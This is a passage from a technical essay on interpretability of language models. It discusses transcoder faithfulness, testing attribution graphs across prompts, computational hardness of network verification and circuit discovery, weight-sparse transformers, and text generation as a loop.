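A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs without computing them the same way. Suppose an MLP computes 2x, and another value y equals x throughout the training text. A transcoder that learns x + y makes no errors on that text. But if a researcher raises x by 1 and leaves y unchanged, the MLP's output rises by 2 and the transcoder's by 1. An attribution graph built with this transcoder would also show a dependence on y that the MLP doesn't have.

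We can detect this by comparing gradients instead of outputs. In the example, the gradients with respect to x and y are (2, 0) for the MLP and (1, 1) for the transcoder, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made this comparison for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of only about 0.3.

Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP. The similarity was 0.3 with only these "neuron features" and about 0.05 with only the other features. Across 13 open-source transcoders, neuron features were a minority of all features but accounted for a large share of activity in late layers, often more than half.

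The remaining features also depend more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 of a million features appeared in both versions, and nearly half of these were neuron features. A feature that disappears when training is repeated is unlikely to be part of the model.

Two findings strengthen the case for tracing neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did better at matching the model's predictions when they kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a small linear correction.

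Transcoders still have some advantages. For about three quarters of the two-word phrases tested, they had a feature that responded to that particular phrase, while single neurons almost never did. It is unclear whether the model itself represents these phrases separately. The gradient comparison covers only small changes in per-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show that every graph built from other features is wrong.

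Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A single Dallas feature can reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly by writing "Texas" to the first and "Austin" to the second. The graph would then have an edge from Dallas to Austin and none from Texas to Austin, even though removing the Texas signal from the real model would also remove "Austin".

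The training penalty favours this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features have a total of 2. The merged feature therefore receives a smaller penalty, as long as the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the length.

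Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph hides this exchange because it collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. In preliminary evidence from Shabalin and Piotrowski on two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less. A graph with short paths is therefore easier to read but may omit steps that the model takes, so it is sensible to compare it with a per-layer graph of the same prompt.

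### Testing a graph beyond its prompt

In concolic execution, the solver picks the next input. Researchers who study a language model have to pick it themselves, and an easy input can make a graph look better than it is. The formula `1 + 1.96a` gives the correct output for `a` = 10 and `b` = 4, and it will pass every test that changes only `a`. It fails only when `b` changes, because it treats a value that depends on `b` as fixed. Researchers should therefore include prompts that change what the heads attend to or which features are active.

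One approach is to keep the features from a single graph and observe them on related prompts. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which studies how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The researchers took the most influential features from this prompt's graph and observed them on about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years.

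Some features were much more or less general than the original prompt suggested. One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year was, so it doesn't compare two numbers. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help find a later year. A graph for 1711 alone shows that these features contribute, but not what they do for 1745.

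Researchers can also use the labels from a graph to predict the effect of an intervention. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) start from questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, then run a few related prompts and group the features by the words they respond to. One feature responded to "is" in the original prompt. In the related prompts, it responded to various small words just before "capital", so it seems to promote that word.

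They then suppressed the features for one state and boosted those for another. Gemma-2-2B switched to the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. Choosing features by influence alone also did badly. With Texas as the target, labelled groups produced the switch for 40 of 49 states and the most influential features did so for 6, so the labels carry information that the influence scores don't.

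The results are weaker for intermediate steps. Some of the successful swaps boosted features for the answer itself, which is little evidence of how the model normally finds it. Each state also had its own graph, so the experiment tested whether the labels carry over between states, but not whether a single graph does. On questions about the first names of painters, the success rate was only 18.9%.

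A third test is to trace the behaviour again on a reworded prompt. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for models that rate text, though it found circuits by patching instead of with transcoders. For one task, the 200 strongest edges before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 75%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65 to 70%, so the rewording made no more difference than the choice of examples.

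A graph also depends on the output it explains, as a slice depends on its criterion. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces both the next token and the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity graphs reduced the probe's average score from 103 to 41 without changing any next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graphs changed every next token but barely affected the score. A researcher who traces only the next token can therefore miss a concept that the model represents but does not express. The probe graphs varied across prompts but shared a core of features, which are the best candidates for a more general explanation.

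Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. They suggest merging graphs from many prompts, but this may not be enough, because the features can split a general pattern into separate parts. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while transcoder graphs of the same task show the separate lookup features described earlier. Merging those graphs would produce a longer list of lookups, and researchers would still have to identify the helix themselves.

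## Why networks without branches or loops remain hard to analyse

Concolic execution covered every input of the example program in two runs. It can't do the same for Tip's program, which adds and multiplies the numbers from 1 to `n`, because each value of `n` makes the loop run a different number of times and so produces its own path. A transformer that predicts a single token has no such loop. Some questions that nobody can answer for programs in general therefore have answers for networks, but finding them can take far too long.

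### Undecidable and intractable questions

A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Huang and colleagues point out that recovering a binary's complete control-flow graph is undecidable in general. Three features of programs lead to results like this, and a forward pass lacks all of them:

| Programs in general | One forward pass |
|---|---|
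| A loop can repeat without limit | Each layer runs once |
| A jump can go to any address the program computes | The layers have a fixed order, and a router can only choose from a fixed list of experts |
| Memory can keep growing | The length of the text determines the number of activations |

A forward pass at finite precision has a finite number of possible inputs and ends after a known number of operations. Any question about its output is therefore decidable, because an analyst could in principle run the network on every input. In practice there are too many inputs to try. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. Running the network on all of them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10^30 years.

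Programs on real computers are also decidable in principle, because their memory is finite. If a program with no outside input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so an analyst could detect an endless loop by recording every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is too many to record, so the difference between programs and networks is larger in theory than in practice.

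The remaining obstacle is intractability. A question is intractable if some procedure can answer it, but every procedure that does takes too long on large cases. Computer scientists usually consider a procedure fast enough if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Trying all combinations of n on/off switches takes 2^n steps, which exceeds any fixed power of n once n is large enough.

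### Counting patterns and routes

As explained earlier, a ReLU network has one linear formula for each activation pattern. With 20 ReLUs there can be 2^20 patterns, or 1,048,576.

Twenty ReLUs have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of on and off, but sometimes far fewer can occur. If the 20 ReLUs form one layer that reads two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, so at most 211 patterns can occur. With 20 or more inputs, all 1,048,576 are possible. GPT-2 small uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, but a ReLU layer of the same size, with 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, could have more than 10^700 patterns.

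The number of routes through a network multiplies in a similar way. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, which gives 13^12 routes, or about 2.3 × 10^13. If a route can also pass through or skip each MLP, there are about 9.5 × 10^16.

The combined effect of many routes is easy to calculate if their effects are linear. Suppose each layer has two heads, which multiply a signal by 0.5 and 0.2, and a skip that leaves it unchanged. Each layer then multiplies the signal by 1.7. Two layers multiply it by 2.89, which is the sum over all nine routes, and twelve layers multiply it by about 583. An analyst can get this total with a few multiplications, without listing the 531,441 routes. Attribution graphs rely on the same shortcut.

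The shortcut fails if a ReLU between the layers might switch on or off. The effect of one route then depends on whether signals from the other routes keep the ReLU on, so an analyst can't calculate the effects separately and add them up.

### Why checking a ReLU network is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a method that avoids checking the patterns one by one is unlikely to work in general. They proved that verification, the problem of determining whether any input within given limits can produce an output within given limits, is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

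NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time procedure can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a polynomial-time method for one could be used to solve them all in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, so whether P equals NP remains an open question.

The standard example is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". We can turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and give the clause above the score

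1 - ReLU(x₃ - x₁ - x₂).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the score is 0 when x₁ and x₂ are false and x₃ is true, the only case in which the clause fails. Otherwise it is 1. The network adds up the scores, so the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also outputs x - ReLU(2x - 1) for each input x, and the question requires all these outputs to be zero, which happens only when every input is 0 or 1.

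A fast method for deciding whether this network can reach the required outputs would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Given an activation pattern, standard methods can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists, because fixing the pattern makes the network linear. As in concolic execution, each path is easy to analyse, but there are so many that choosing among them is hard.

This result concerns the worst case. The networks people train may be easier to verify than those built from difficult 3-SAT problems, and verification tools succeed on many small networks.

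### Why finding the right circuit is hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as the parts. Their findings include:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
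| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most u neurons change the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Which neurons respond to every input in one set and to none in another? | Polynomial time |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that contains NP and is probably larger. The question about every input is in this class because even checking a proposed circuit is hard, as it requires searching for an input on which the circuit fails. The questions about one given input are easier because an analyst can translate them into 3-SAT and use existing solvers, which often do well on practical problems.

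Finding a small circuit remains hard even if the network has few layers and the circuit has few neurons. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out polynomial-time methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

They do offer an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. If the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, removing one of them must break the network, because the complete network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a neuron in about 12 tests for 3,072 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

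Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how far such a circuit can be from the smallest one. In their example, six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six parts with XOR, and the result is always x₂. Several circuits reproduce it:

| Parts kept | What an analyst can still remove |
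|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Part 6 on its own |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Parts 2 and 3 together, but no single part |
| 2 and 4 | Nothing, although a smaller circuit exists |
| 1 | Nothing, and no working circuit is smaller |

A method that starts with all six parts and deletes one at a time, as ACDC does, would remove part 6 and then stop, because deleting any one of the other five changes the result. It would keep five parts although part 1 works alone. The example is difficult because adding a part can break a working circuit, as adding part 2 to part 1 does. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts never breaks a circuit, deleting one part at a time leaves a circuit from which nothing more can be removed. Even then, a smaller circuit made of different parts may exist.

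Verification tools have also found circuits with guarantees for small image classifiers. They run a network and a circuit side by side on the same input and prove that their outputs stay close for every small change to a set of images. On the image collection CIFAR-10, finding each circuit this way took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a method that tests only sample images. But only 46.5% of the circuits from the faster method stayed accurate under all the small changes, and on three other collections the share was between 9.5% and 27.6%. The proven circuits were only slightly larger than those from the faster method.

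The guarantee holds only near particular images, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools are limited for the most advanced models. Researchers who study those models have to use methods without such guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces one such method, CircuitLasso. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because a method can be fast if it doesn't have to find the smallest circuit every time.

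Adolfi and colleagues think the hardness results help explain why circuits that match a model on test inputs often fail on others. This is plausible, since a fast method is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits than circuits that work on every input. But the results don't establish it, because trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it.

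### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. To prove more precise limits, computer scientists often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, for some constant c greater than 0, every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case.

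In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c, but still much faster than a polynomial. An internal Claude model independently found another such algorithm, which Anthropic describes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

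The refutation affects some results about networks but not others:

| Claim | Assumption behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method verifies every ReLU network | P differs from NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time method always finds the smallest circuit for a given input | P differs from NP | Stands |
| Small depth and small circuits don't make the search tractable | FPT differs from W[1] | Stands |
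| Verifying a network with r ReLUs takes time 2^(cr) in the worst case | ETH | Lost its support |

FPT and W[1] are classes of problems used to study which restrictions make a hard problem tractable. If ETH were true, the two classes would differ. Its refutation removes one reason to believe that they differ, but doesn't show that they are equal.

The last claim would have followed from translating 3-SAT into a network with one ReLU per variable and one per clause. ETH implied that 3-SAT is exponentially hard even with only a few clauses per variable, so some networks with r ReLUs would also have been exponentially hard to verify. Fortnow stresses that such consequences may still be true even though the assumption behind them is false.

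The new algorithm probably won't speed up network analysis either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Expressing a network's arithmetic bit by bit also takes many variables for every weight. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

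### Two binaries with the same difficulty

Some compiled programs, such as cryptographic code, are hard to trace even though their control flow is simple. The running time of cryptographic code can reveal a secret key if the key affects which branch the program takes or which address it reads. Programmers therefore write constant-time code, in which neither depends on a secret. They replace branches that depend on a secret with arithmetic, as in the if-converted version of the example program, and make loops run a fixed number of times.

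An analyst can unroll those loops and match every write to its reads. The resulting graph is still dense, because good encryption mixes its input thoroughly. The widely used cipher AES works on blocks of 16 bytes and has at least ten rounds. Changing one input byte can affect four bytes after the first round and all 16 after the second. If each input byte has its own taint label, every byte has all 16 labels from then on. These labels are correct, since every output byte does depend on every input byte.

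People understand AES well despite its dense dependencies, because it repeats a few simple steps. A reverse engineer who recognises it can replace a long stretch of instructions with the cipher's name. Dense dependencies therefore make tracing uninformative, but people can still understand a system if it has a short description. A trained network doesn't come with such a description, and one may not exist.

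Compiled neural networks are a more direct example of this. Companies often compile a network into an ordinary executable so that it runs efficiently on a particular device. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that recovers the network's operators, the connections between them, and its weights from such a file. Recompiling the recovered network gives a program that behaves like the original.

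Decompiling a neural network is a complete success by the usual standards if the analyst learns which instructions implement a matrix multiplication and which numbers it uses. But an interpretability researcher starts with that information, and it doesn't show why the network classifies an image as a cat.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Networks may be harder to trace than most programs partly because they are densely connected. Zhang and colleagues observed that a program's data-flow graph is usually sparse, whereas nearly every neuron in a network affects each output. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers make this explanation testable, because the researchers could compare them with ordinary models that predict text equally well.

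The researchers train a sparse model by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually reduce the number they keep. They also limit the activations so that about one in four is nonzero at the points where components read, compute or write.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. As mentioned earlier, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the rest of the model couldn't easily do the task without it.

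This suggests that density makes circuits considerably larger than the tasks require. The comparison doesn't isolate density completely, because the training method also made activations sparser. Nor did sparse weights make every circuit easy to trace. Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, each of which took about a day:

| Task | Main parts | Their connections to the rest of the model | Could researchers trace it without task examples? |
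|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Closing a nested list | 6 | 283 | Probably not |

The count for nested lists leaves out 59 parts and 1,217 connections. The circuit for strings averages 10 connections per part, so following every connection for two steps leads to about 100 places. The circuit for nested lists averages 47, so two steps lead to more than 2,000.

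Understanding that circuit gave the researchers a second way to fool the model, besides the long lists described earlier. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before an ordinary list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its readability, but a wider model needs more computation.

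To study ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. In one test, they changed a value in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the sparse model may compute the same result in a different way from the dense one.

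A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weights one at a time in sparse models and in dense ones, including the small language model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had a clear function, far more than in the dense models. But the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so explaining each weight does not yet explain the model's behaviour.

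### Text generation brings the loop back

A language model generates text by repeating the forward pass. After each pass, the surrounding software uses the model's scores to choose a token and adds it to the text. The longer text is then the input to the next pass.

The choice of token acts as a branch, much like a router's choice of experts. Suppose the software always takes the token with the highest score, and "yes" scores 2.00 while "no" scores 1.99. Raising the score of "no" by 0.005 doesn't change which token is chosen, but raising it by 0.02 does, and may change everything the model writes afterwards. Gradient methods can't follow an influence through this kind of branch either.

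An attribution graph for a later token treats the tokens already written as given. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a graph for the answer may lead back to a number in the reasoning, but it can't show where that number came from. To find out, the researcher needs another graph for the token where the number first appeared, and perhaps more for the tokens that led to it.

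This loop is easier to record than a loop in a program. Apart from rounding differences, the weights and the text so far determine all the activations in the next pass, so the text is a complete record of what carries over from one pass to the next. For an equally complete record of a program's loop, a debugger would have to save all the program's registers and memory after every repetition. However, the text doesn't show why the model produced each token, and its words may not describe the computation that generated them.

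The loop also affects which questions are decidable. A model that can read only a fixed number of tokens has finitely many possible inputs. If it also always chooses the highest-scoring next token, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself, though finding out which by running it could take longer than the age of the universe.

Many models can also run code and store files. If a model starts a program and waits for the result, it will answer only if that program finishes. With unlimited storage, predicting whether such a system will finish is again the halting problem, so no general procedure can do it, even with a full understanding of every forward pass.
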